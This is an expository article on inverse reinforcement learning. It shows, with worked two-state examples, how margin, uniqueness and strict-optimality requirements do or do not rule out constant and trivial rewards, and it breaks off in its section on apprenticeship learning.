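# Ruling out the constant reward: margin, uniqueness and strict-optimality requirements

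## Why a constant reward makes every policy optimal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Arora and Doshi define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. Engineers want to do this because people often find a task easier to demonstrate than to score by hand. Scientists can also use it to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing, a use Ng and Russell already had in mind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

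If every state and action earns the same reward, no policy can earn more than any other, so every policy is optimal. The claim "this agent maximizes some reward" is then true of every agent, including one that acts at random. Researchers therefore rule out the constant reward, for instance by requiring that each chosen action be better than the alternatives by some margin, or that the observed policy be the only optimal one. Whether such a requirement makes the claim falsifiable depends on its exact wording and on which kinds of reward the observer allows.

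### States, policies and values

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability for each starting state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one draws the action at random with fixed probabilities.

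The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ to the power t times its size, so with γ = 0.5 a reward of 8 is worth 4 if it comes one step later and 2 if it comes two steps later. The value V(s) of a policy in state s is the expected sum of all the discounted rewards that an agent collects if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows the policy from then on:

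Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is what the agent gains or loses by taking that action once and then going back to its policy.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value, averaged over the starting states. If every state has some chance of being the start, this is equivalent to no action in any state having a positive advantage. The actions the policy takes then have an advantage of 0. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if every action the policy doesn't take has a negative advantage, the policy is the unique optimum. An action is strictly optimal in a state when its action value is higher than that of every alternative. The margin, or action gap, is the difference between its action value and that of the best alternative.

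This literature calls the observed agent the "expert", however poorly it performs. Attributing a reward to the expert means naming one under which its policy is optimal. There are usually many such rewards, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible set as all the objectives that the expert may be optimizing. Recent work still defines membership in this set by the inequality above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) writes it as a sign constraint, under which every advantage must be zero or negative. A constant reward satisfies this constraint because it makes every advantage zero.

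### The constant reward

Let the reward be some number c in every state and for every action. The agent then collects c at each step whatever it does, and the value of any policy from any state is

V = c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Neither the policy nor the state appears on the right-hand side, so all policies, including stochastic ones, have the same value and are optimal. This holds in every environment and for every discount factor γ. The tie therefore remains in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the observer has to infer the discount factor along with the reward.

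Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call constant rewards "degenerate solutions". The most common example is the zero reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) notes that such a reward is feasible in theory but fails to separate the expert's policy from any other. A new agent trained on it could end up with any policy.

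More data does not rule out the constant reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that in reward learning generally, several rewards can fit the observations equally well even when the observations are unlimited. The paper adds that this ambiguity is often harmless, since all the fitting rewards may lead to the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity is plainly harmful when the constant reward is one of the rewards that fit.

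In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experiment is one environment together with the agent's behaviour in it, and no single experiment can establish that the agent's reward is not constant. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a definite goal. For the same reason, no algorithm can reliably detect agents whose reward is constant. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize every indifferent agent would also misjudge agents that have a goal, since an indifferent agent could behave the same way. An observer who watches an agent in one environment and rules out the constant reward is therefore making an assumption that the behaviour cannot justify.

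### Rewards that vary and still make no difference

Some rewards vary across both states and actions but still leave all policies tied, so excluding constant rewards does not eliminate all such ties. A very small environment is enough to show this.

The environment has two states, A and B. In each state the agent can "stay" or "switch" to the other state, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. The four deterministic policies are "always stay", "always switch", "go to A and remain" (stay at A, switch at B) and "go to B and remain" (stay at B, switch at A).

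Now suppose the agent earns 0 for staying at A, 1 for leaving A, −1 for staying at B and −2 for leaving B. Although these rewards differ, every policy is optimal, just as under the zero reward. Starting from A, "always stay" earns 0 at every step. "Go to B and remain" earns 1 and then −1 for ever, which after discounting is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 0. "Always switch" earns 1, −2, 1, −2, …, which after discounting is 1 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 + … = 0. Starting from B, all four policies have a discounted return of −2.

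The numbers come from a recipe known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and for each move from s to s′ add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 0 at A and 2 at B. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s′) added at the next, because discounting multiplies the latter by γ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent doesn't choose where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive number may alter which policies are optimal.

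A constant reward is a case of shaping. If the potential has the same value k in both states, the added term is (γ − 1)k at every step, and we can choose k to make this term any constant. So a constant reward plus shaping can also be written as the zero reward plus a shaping term.

Skalse and Abate call a reward "trivial" if all policies have equal value under it. Every shaped zero reward is trivial, by the cancellation above. If every state has some chance of being the start, every trivial reward is also a shaped zero reward. If all policies have equal value, every action in every state has an advantage of 0, so Q(s, a) = V(s), and rearranging the formula for Q gives R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state). This is a shaping term with potential −V. In the two-state example, a reward that may depend on state and action has four free numbers, a trivial reward has two (the potentials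 of A and B), and a constant reward has one.

Forbidding constant rewards therefore does not rule out every trivial reward. An observer who forbids only constant rewards can still choose 0, 1, −1 and −2, and every policy is optimal under that reward.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Now suppose that at each step the agent receives reward x if it is at A and y if it is at B, whichever action it then takes. The geometric sums give the following values.

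| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2x | 2y |
| Always switch | (4x + 2y) / 3 | (2x + 4y) / 3 |
| Go to A and remain | 2x | x + y |
| Go to B and remain | x + y | 2y |

If x is greater than y, "go to A and remain" is the unique optimal policy. It is at least as good as every other policy from both states and better than each from at least one. At A, the action value is 2x for staying and x + 0.5(x + y) for switching once and then returning. At B, it is x + y for switching and y + 0.5(x + y) for staying one step longer. In both states the policy's action is better by (x − y)/2, which is positive, so the policy is strictly optimal. If y is greater than x, "go to B and remain" is the unique optimum, by the same calculation with the letters exchanged.

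"Always stay" is optimal only when x equals y. If x is larger, the agent should leave B, and if y is larger, it should leave A. "Always switch" is also optimal only when x equals y, because otherwise the agent leaves the better state whenever it is there. But when x equals y, the reward is constant and every policy is optimal. An observer who allows only state rewards and excludes constant ones can therefore attribute a reward to two of the four policies, but not to "always stay" or "always switch".

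In this example, a state reward is trivial exactly when it is constant, because the agent can always choose its next state. This does not hold in general. If "stay" and "switch" both led to the same next state, the agent's choices would never affect the rewards it collected, so every state reward would be trivial, even if it varied between states.

Whether a reward is trivial also depends on which policies are compared. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a reward as trivial *on* a set of policies when they all have equal value. With x = 1 and y = 0, "always stay" is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and "always switch" is worth 4/3 from A and 2/3 from B. Averaged over the two starting states, each policy is worth 1, so the reward is trivial on the set containing only these two policies but not on the set of all four.

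### Rewards that depend on the action as well

If the observer lets the reward depend on the action, the two failing policies are easy to rescue. Take any deterministic policy, in any environment, and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that this policy prescribes and 0 whenever it takes another. This is the indicator reward of the policy. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − γ) from every state, and no agent can do better, since no step ever pays more than 1. An agent that departs from the policy once and then returns to it collects 0 at that step and 1 at all later ones. The two action values are

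- for the prescribed action, 1 + γ/(1 − γ)
- for any other action, 0 + γ/(1 − γ)

and the gap between them is exactly 1. It makes no difference where the other action leads, because the policy has the same value everywhere. Nor does the discount factor matter. The policy is strictly optimal in every state and so is the unique optimum. For "always stay" in the two-state example the indicator reward pays 1 for staying and 0 for switching; with γ = 0.5 staying is worth 2 and switching once is worth 1. (The size of the gap is a matter of units. A reward of 7 in place of 1 gives a gap of 7.)

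In an appendix on what reward functions can express, Skalse and Abate use a shifted version of this reward, which gives 0 for the actions they want to be optimal and −1 for the rest. They consider defining a task as a policy, which a reward expresses if it makes that policy optimal, or even uniquely optimal. Under this definition, every deterministic policy has a reward that expresses it, and they call the problem "rather trivial". For most of their paper they make the much stronger requirement that the reward reproduce a whole ranking of policies.

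The indicator reward may look like a trick that a sensible observer could simply forbid, but it has a great deal of company. The formula for Q, rearranged, shows what every feasible reward looks like for a deterministic expert:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − p(s, a)

Here p(s, a) is a penalty, equal to 0 for the expert's action and at least 0 for any other, and V is any function of the state. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The part with V is pure shaping. The reward is trivial if all penalties are 0, and the expert's policy is the unique optimum if every other action has a penalty above 0. The indicator reward is the case where every other action has a penalty of 1 and V is 1/(1 − γ) in every state.

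The formula also explains why state rewards worked so badly for "always stay". A state reward is the same for staying and for switching, so the penalty for switching must equal 0.5 × (V(A) − V(B)) at A and 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)) at B. The two penalties add up to 0 and neither may be negative, so both are 0 and the reward is trivial.

Without that restriction, the trivial rewards are a small part of the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states that for an optimal expert the feasible set has as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. In the two-state example, the feasible set has four dimensions and the trivial rewards have two. Removing the trivial rewards from the feasible set of "always stay" therefore removes only a plane from a four-dimensional region, and a reward drawn at random from that region would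 almost surely not lie on the plane. Ng and Russell saw that the many remaining rewards needed separate treatment, so they chose among the feasible rewards with a linear program that favours those that best separate the expert from other policies.

### Two kinds of emptiness and a test

The statement "this agent maximizes some reward" can be empty for two reasons. One reward may fit every policy, as the constant reward and any other trivial reward do. Or every policy may have a reward written to fit it alone, as the indicator reward is. An agent trained on the constant reward may behave in any way, while an agent trained on the indicator reward copies the expert. It can do so because the observer already knew the expert's policy and wrote it into the reward. An observer who has seen what the expert does at A but not at B cannot fill in the indicator reward at B, and learns nothing about B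 from the reward at A.

Most of the requirements that researchers impose target the first kind of emptiness, and they may not address the second. To distinguish the two, we can check whether some possible behaviour fails the requirement. If so, the requirement has content. For each proposal, we therefore look for a policy to which no permitted reward can be attributed.

"Some reward makes the policy optimal" is true of every policy, and so is "some non-constant reward makes the policy optimal" if the reward may depend on the action. "Some non-trivial reward makes the policy optimal" is false of "always stay" and "always switch" if rewards depend only on the state. If rewards may also depend on the action, it is true of all four deterministic policies and rules out only policies that give both actions some probability in both states. Such a policy can be optimal only if all four advantages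 are 0, which makes the reward trivial. An agent that tosses a coin at every step is therefore not maximizing any non-trivial reward in this environment. Skalse and Abate give a related example, in which no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the unique optimum.

The verdict on "always stay" depends on what the observer counts as a state, so it is less secure than it looks from the algebra. If the state records the agent's last action as well as its position, there are four states, such as "at A, having just stayed". A reward of 1 in the two states where the agent has just stayed, and 0 in the other two, then depends only on the state and makes "always stay" strictly optimal with a gap of 0.5. The agent's behaviour is unchanged, but it now meets the requirement it failed when the state recorded only position.

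## Requiring each chosen action to beat the alternatives by a margin

Requiring a gap between the expert's action and the alternatives excludes every trivial reward, constant or not. Ng and Russell use this idea in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method starts from an exact condition for a state reward to make the expert's policy optimal.

### The condition on a state reward

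Let a₁ be the action the expert takes in a given state. For "go to A and remain" in the two-state example, a₁ means staying at A and switching at B. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the corresponding table for another action a.

Under a state reward R(s), two actions can differ only in where they lead. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the next state is worth at least as much on average after a₁ as after any other action:

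P₁V ≥ PₐV

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives this inequality from the definition of the action value. The value V depends on the reward in turn. In each state it is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and substituting this into the inequality gives Ng and Russell's condition:

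(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The entry of the matrix (I − γP₁)⁻¹ for states s and t is the expected number of times the expert is in t if it starts in s, with later visits discounted. Each row of the product (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ corresponds to one state i and one alternative action a. It lists how many more discounted visits each state receives if the expert takes a₁ at i than if it takes a once and then returns to its policy. We call this row the visit vector F. The margin of a₁ over a is the sum of the entries of F, each multiplied by the reward of its state.

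Under "go to A and remain", an expert whose next state is A makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to A and none to B. An expert whose next state is B makes one visit to B and then 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to A. The visit vector is therefore (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). It is the same in both states, because the expert chooses between A and B as its next state in each. With reward x at A and y at B, the condition is x − y ≥ 0. Ng and Russell's quantity, x − y, is twice the gap in action value found earlier, (x − y)/2, because it leaves out the discount on the next step.

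Every constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) wherever the expert starts, so the entries of each visit vector, which are differences in discounted visits, add up to 0. A reward that is the same in every state therefore gives a margin of 0.

### The linear program

Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, Ng and Russell choose one by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently because everything in it is linear in the unknowns. The unknowns here are the rewards of the states:

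maximize (sum over states of the smallest F·R) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F·R ≥ 0 for every state and every other action, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state

The first constraint is the condition for the policy to be optimal. It keeps the program inside the feasible set.

The first term of the objective adds up the margins over all states. The margin in each state is the smallest F·R among the alternatives, which measures how far the expert's action beats the next-best one. A large margin in one state can therefore make up for a tie in another. Ng and Russell's comparison with the next-best action is one of several possible measures. The lecture slides from Brown University (2024) instead add up the margins over all other actions, which gives more weight to states in which the expert avoids many bad options.

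The reward is bounded by Rmax because doubling a reward that gives a positive margin also doubles the margin. Without the bound, the margin could grow without limit, leaving the program with no maximum.

The last term is a penalty on the size of the reward. ‖R‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ (lambda) is a number set by the analyst. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, compares this penalty to the ones statisticians use to keep a fitted model simple. The penalty tends to leave most states with a reward of 0.

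Ng and Russell tried the method on small problems. One was a grid of 5 × 5 squares. The Gradient reproduces a reward from the paper in which only one state carries any reward. As they raised λ, the estimated reward became simpler. They also used a continuous version of the grid, where the agent could be at any point in a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, with some noise. The true reward was 1 in the corner region between 0.8 and 1 on both axes, and 0 elsewhere. Because the program could not list a reward for every point, it looked for a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, and it produced reasonable approximations.

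In these grid problems the expert was maximizing a reward that varied from state to state. The experiments therefore test how well the program recovers such a reward when one exists, but not what it returns when no varying state reward can explain the expert's behaviour.

### When the size penalty wins

For "go to A and remain", with rewards between −1 and 1, the program is small enough to solve by hand. The margin is x − y in each of two states, so the objective is

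2(x − y) − λ(|x| + |y|)

Raising x from 0 increases the margin by 2 per unit and the penalty by λ per unit, and lowering y from 0 does the same. If λ is below 2, both changes improve the objective all the way to the bound, so the answer is x = 1, y = −1. If λ is above 2, both changes make the objective worse, so the answer is (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, every reward with x at least 0 and y at most 0 is equally good.

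As λ increases, the solution switches abruptly from the largest permitted reward to zero, because doubling a reward doubles both its margins and its penalty, and therefore the objective. If any feasible reward has a positive objective, the program scales it up to the bound. Otherwise, zero is optimal. The critical λ is the largest ratio of summed margin to L1 norm that any feasible reward achieves. It doesn't depend on Rmax, but it does depend on how the margin is defined. If we had measured margins in action values, with the discount included, the threshold in the example would have been 1 instead of 2.

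With more states there is an intermediate range. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, in each of which the agent can choose freely where to be next, and the expert always chooses A. Let the rewards be x, y and z. The margin over going to B is x − y and the margin over going to C is x − z, so the objective is 3 times the smaller of these, minus λ(|x| + |y| + |z|). To widen the margin from below, the program has to lower y and z together, which costs 2λ per unit and gains 3. Raising x costs only λ for the same gain. The solutions are

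| λ | Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reward in the first row, the expert likes A and dislikes B and C. Under the second, the expert likes A and is neutral about B and C. These two rewards rank all policies the same way, since the first is twice the second minus 1. Under the third, the expert has no preference at all. The expert's behavior is the same in every row, and only the analyst's choice of λ differs.

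For "always stay" in the two-state example, the only feasible state rewards are constant, and all their margins are 0. Any positive λ makes the zero reward the best solution, and at λ = 0 every constant from −1 to 1 is equally good. The program returns a reward in both cases and cannot report failure, so the observer must check the summed margin to learn whether that reward distinguishes the expert's policy from any other.

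A penalty on reward size, often introduced to guard against arbitrary rewards, is useful only when something else keeps the reward away from zero. On its own, it selects the worst of these rewards, the zero reward, because that is always the smallest one under which the expert is optimal. Requiring the absolute rewards to add up to 1 excludes zero but still allows a reward of ½ in both states of the example, which leaves every policy optimal. Requiring a fixed positive margin excludes both the zero reward and this constant one.

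### The geometry of feasible rewards

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this second route. They also consider only state rewards and start from Ng and Russell's condition, but they treat each visit vector F as a point with n coordinates, where n is the number of states. A reward R defines a flat surface through the origin (a hyperplane, or a line in two dimensions) containing all points whose product with R is 0. The condition F·R ≥ 0 means that all the visit vectors lie on that surface or on the same side of it. Finding a reward that explains the expert then means finding such a surface.

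They sort all problems with finitely many states and actions into three regimes by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the visit vectors, which is the smallest convex shape containing them all.

- In Regime 1 the origin is in the interior of the hull. Every surface through the origin has points on both sides, so no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- In Regime 2 the origin is on the boundary of the hull. Some non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, but the surface always passes through at least one of the points, so there is a tie somewhere and the policy is never strictly optimal.
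- In Regime 3 the origin is outside the hull. Some reward makes the policy strictly optimal, and infinitely many do even if we ignore differences of scale.

The classification sets aside actions with identical effects, for which F is zero. Regime 1, which would hold the policies that no reward can explain, is empty. The entries of every visit vector add up to 0, so all the points and their hull lie in the hyperplane defined by the constant reward, and the hull has no interior in the full space. The constant reward of 1 in every state is non-zero and satisfies F·R = 0 for every state and action, so it makes every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio reject the zero reward because it allows any policy to be optimal, and the same objection applies to the constant reward.

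The four deterministic policies of the two-state example come out as follows.

| Policy | Visit vector at A | Visit vector at B | Optimal when | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | x = y | 2 |
| Always switch | (−2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −2/3) | x = y | 2 |
| Go to A and remain | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x ≥ y | 3 |
| Go to B and remain | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | y ≥ x | 3 |

"Always stay" has two visit vectors that are equal in length and opposite in direction. Every line through the origin separates them except the one that passes through both, which corresponds to the constant rewards. So the policy falls in Regime 2 and passes the non-zero test, even though no state reward gives the agent a reason to stay.

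The classification recovers its apparent intended meaning if we require a non-constant reward, or equivalently if we define "interior" relative to the hyperplane that contains the visit vectors. "Always stay" and "always switch" then move to Regime 1. Regime 2 keeps the policies that some non-constant reward explains but no reward makes strictly optimal. One example, in the three-state environment, is an expert that stays put at A and at B but goes from C to A. This policy is optimal only if A and B are equally good and C is no better, so the reward (1, 1, 0) explains it. Since the expert could then move from A to B without losing any reward, no state reward makes the policy strictly optimal. An observer who requires a margin would reject this expert even though it plainly avoids C.

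### Fixing the margin and minimizing the size

Komanduru and Honorio build their method on Regime 3. They call a problem β-strictly separable, for β (beta) above 0, if some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 gives a margin of at least β over every alternative in every state. Such a β exists exactly in Regime 3, because strictly positive margins have a smallest member and we can rescale the reward so that its absolute values add up to 1. For "go to A and remain", the largest possible β is 1, because x − y cannot exceed |x| + |y|, which is 1.

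They then reverse the roles of margin and size. Where the earlier program pushes the margin as high as the bound on the reward allows, theirs fixes the margin at 1 and looks for the smallest reward that achieves it:

minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to F·R ≥ 1 for every state and every other action

Requiring a margin of at least 1 loses no generality, because any reward with positive margins can be scaled until the smallest is 1. The problem is then a version of the support vector machine, which separates groups of points by a flat surface that keeps its distance from them. Here the surface separates the visit vectors from the origin. Every constant reward, including zero, violates the constraint. The analyst has no λ to choose, so there is no threshold at which the answer becomes the zero reward.

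Unlike the earlier program, this one does not always have a solution. For "always stay" it requires both 2(x − y) ≥ 1 and −2(x − y) ≥ 1, which is impossible, so the program rules out that behaviour. It has a solution exactly when the behaviour is strictly optimal under some state reward.

The fixed-margin program also fails when two actions have identical effects, which is hardly the expert's fault. Suppose we add to the two-state example a third state from which both actions lead to A. The visit vector there is zero, so the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1, and no state reward can satisfy it, however clearly the expert prefers A to B elsewhere. Ng and Russell's summed margin allows the tie and would still return a reward for A. One redundant action is enough to make the fixed-margin program infeasible, and whether there is one depends on whoever listed the actions. Komanduru and Honorio assume that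 this case does not occur.

When a solution exists, it need not be unique. For "go to A and remain" the program minimizes |x| + |y| subject to x − y ≥ 1. The minimum is 1, and every reward of the form (1 − t, −t) with t between 0 and 1 achieves it, including (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1). These rewards differ only by a constant, which does not affect the margin. The choice of constant therefore depends only on the L1 norm, which is smallest when 0 is a median of the rewards. With two states, any number between the two rewards is a median, so many constants give the same minimum. With three states the median is a single number, and for the expert that always goes to A the program's only solution is (1, 0, 0).

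The choice between these solutions doesn't matter within the original environment, but it can matter if someone uses the reward elsewhere. Suppose a new environment adds an exit from A to a state with reward 0, from which the agent never returns. Under (1, 0) the agent at A earns 2 by remaining and 1 by leaving, so it remains. Under (0, −1) it earns 0 either way, so it is indifferent. Both rewards explain the original behaviour equally well, so the observer's choice between them determines what they predict the agent would do at the exit.

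### How many observations the margin requires

In practice the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities and must estimate them from observed movements, so the visit vectors are slightly wrong. The margin absorbs this error. Without a margin, a reward that makes the expert optimal under the estimates may not do so in the true environment.

The argument in Komanduru and Honorio is short. Suppose every entry of the estimated visit vectors is within ε of the truth. The error in a margin is then at most ε times ‖R‖₁. The program guarantees an estimated margin of at least 1, so the true margin is at least 1 − ε‖R‖₁, and a small reward is a safe reward. To see how small it must be, take the reward from the definition of separability, which has size 1 and true margin at least β. Its estimated margin is at least β − ε, so dividing it by β − ε gives a reward that meets the program's constraint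 and has size 1/(β − ε). The program's own solution can be no larger. Combining the two bounds, the true margin is at least

1 − ε/(β − ε)

which is 0 or more as long as ε is at most β/2.

They turn this into a number of samples. Let n be the number of states, k the number of actions, d the largest number of next states that any action can lead to from one state, and α a lower limit on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program's reward makes the expert optimal in the true environment if the number of samples m satisfies

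m ≥ (64 / (αβ²)) × (((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ)

The number of samples scales as 1/β², where β is the separability, so halving β quadruples the samples needed. β can be small because the expert's choices make little difference to what happens. If each intended move in the two-state example succeeds with probability p and the opposite happens otherwise, the largest β for "go to A and remain" is 2p − 1. The expert's policy is the same at p = 0.95 and p = 0.55, but β falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the second case needs 81 times as many samples.

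As β goes to 0 the bound goes to infinity, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that problems in Regime 2 would need infinitely many samples, because the smallest estimation error can move them into another regime. This is right for the expert who accepts either A or B and avoids C, if moves there sometimes fail at random. Depending on the direction of the error, the estimated probabilities may make a strict preference possible or rule out any preference. The conclusion is wrong for "always stay", whose two visit vectors point in opposite directions. Small errors in the probabilities can change the lengths of these vectors but cannot reverse either one, so the fixed-margin program rejects "always stay" whether there are few observations or many.

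Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to n log n. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the proof covers problems with two actions in which the observed trajectories start in each state equally often. The upper bound above grows at a similar rate if d, k and β stay fixed, since α can be no larger than 1/n.

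Komanduru and Honorio generated sixty random environments, thirty with 5 states and 5 actions and thirty with 7 of each. The discount factor was 0.1, so rewards beyond the next step counted for little, and β was about 0.0032. They estimated the transition probabilities from varying numbers of samples, computed a reward from the estimates, and checked whether it made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their program reached a 100% success rate with slightly more samples than they had calculated to be sufficient. Ng and Russell's linear program and three later methods did far worse.

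They treat an order-of-magnitude estimate, d²/β² × log(nk), as a sufficient number of samples. For 5 states and 5 actions, this is about 8 million. The full bound, with its constants, requires about 700 million for a 95% guarantee when α is at its largest possible value, 1/5. The experiment supports the method and suggests that the guarantee is loose.

The measure of success is also odd. A reward counted as a success if F·R was at least 0 everywhere under the true probabilities, and the zero reward passes that test in every environment, without any samples. Ng and Russell's program would have scored 100% if the experimenters had set λ high enough for it to return the zero reward. It failed only in trials where it returned a non-constant reward that did not pass the test. Success therefore means more for the fixed-margin program, which cannot return a constant reward, than for a method that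 can.

An observer who doesn't know β can still check the result afterwards. If the recovered reward is small compared with 1/ε, where ε is the estimation error implied by the number of samples, then the true margins are very probably not negative. This check works because the program fixes the margin at 1, which makes the size of the reward meaningful.

### Demanding a margin of a given size

So far the margin only had to be positive, and setting it to 1 was a convention. Some work imposes a stricter condition, that the expert's action be better than the alternatives by at least a stated amount. This condition is meaningful only if the analyst also limits the size of the reward, because multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies the margin by 10. Only the ratio of the margin to that limit matters, and the analyst chooses both.

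Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and take the version of the two-state example in which moves succeed with probability p. The largest gap in action value that a state reward can give "go to A and remain" is then 2p − 1. An analyst who requires a gap of at least 0.5 accepts the policy when p is 0.95 and rejects it when p is 0.55, although in both environments the expert goes to A whenever it can and this policy is uniquely optimal under the reward (1, −1). The policy is rejected at p = 0.55 because the agent's actions are unreliable, which is a fact about the environment.

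If rewards may depend on the action, an indicator reward can give 1 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to every other action. The gap is then 2 in every state, so every deterministic policy meets a required gap of 2 or less. Only an expert that mixes several actions in one state still fails, because those actions cannot each beat the others.

The β in this requirement is not quite the same as the β in strict separability. In Komanduru and Honorio's definition, the environment and the policy determine the largest possible β once the analyst has decided to measure rewards by the L1 norm. The analyst still has to assume that this β is positive, which is a real assumption. In a β-margin requirement, the analyst chooses β, as the analyst chooses λ and Rmax in Ng and Russell's program. None of these three numbers comes from observing the expert.

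The choice also affects what an observer can learn. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to estimate the whole feasible reward set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the only restriction on rewards is that they lie between −1 and 1, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities changes the set by a correspondingly small amount. Every reward in the true set then has a close neighbour in the estimated one, and vice versa. The paper uses this to derive how many samples are necessary, and shows that sampling every state and action equally often needs only that many, up to logarithmic factors.

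With a β-margin this regularity fails, and the paper demonstrates it with a counterexample. The expert's action leads to a state s₊ with probability ½ + ε in the true environment and ½ − ε in the estimated one. The two environments are as close as one likes, but if the task is long enough, at least 1 + 1/ε steps, and β is as large as the true environment allows, the paper finds that the estimated set is empty. (As printed, its definition lets every advantage be either 0 or at most −β, which the zero reward satisfies. For the set to be empty, every action that the expert avoids must be worse by β.)

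In the two-state example, suppose moves succeed with probability 0.9 and the analyst requires a gap β of 0.8, with rewards between −1 and 1. Only the state reward (1, −1) meets this requirement, and it does so exactly. If the observer estimates the probability as 0.89, the largest possible gap is 0.78 and no reward qualifies. If the estimate is 0.91, a small range of rewards qualifies. An error of this size would do no harm if β were 0.5. It causes trouble when β is close to the largest gap the environment permits, which the observer has to estimate from the same data.

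This doesn't contradict the sample bound for the fixed-margin program. That bound concerns a single reward, places no limit on its size, and guarantees only that the expert is optimal in the true environment, which requires a margin of 0 there. Estimation error can therefore reduce the margin from 1 under the estimates to 0 in the true environment. A β-margin feasible set requires the full margin in both environments.

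Another counterexample in the same paper shows a similar instability when the observer considers only rewards that depend on the state. Suppose that an expert's action leads to a state s₊ with probability 0.51 and to s₋ with probability 0.49, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert must then value s₊ at least as highly as s₋. If the observer instead estimates the probabilities for the expert's action as 0.49 and 0.51, the same choice implies that the expert values s₋ at least as highly as s₊. An arbitrarily small error can therefore reverse the preference that the observer attributes to the expert. A reward that may also depend on the action avoids this reversal because it can credit the action itself, regardless of which state follows.

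## Requiring the demonstrated policy to outscore other policies

The margins so far compare actions, one state at a time. We can instead compare whole policies by adding up the reward each one earns from the start and requiring the expert's total to be higher. The observer can then estimate the expert's total from recordings of its behaviour, without needing to know its choice in every state.

### Apprenticeship learning

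Drivers can usually list what they care about, such as keeping their distance or staying in a lane, but not say how much each item matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn each item into a feature that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. A feature might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise. They assume the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with known features φ and unknown weights w.

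Under such a reward, a policy's score depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted sums

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and the policy's value, averaged over the starting states, is w·μ(π). In the two-state example we can use one feature for being at A and one for being at B. The weights are then the rewards x and y, and the feature expectations are discounted visits.

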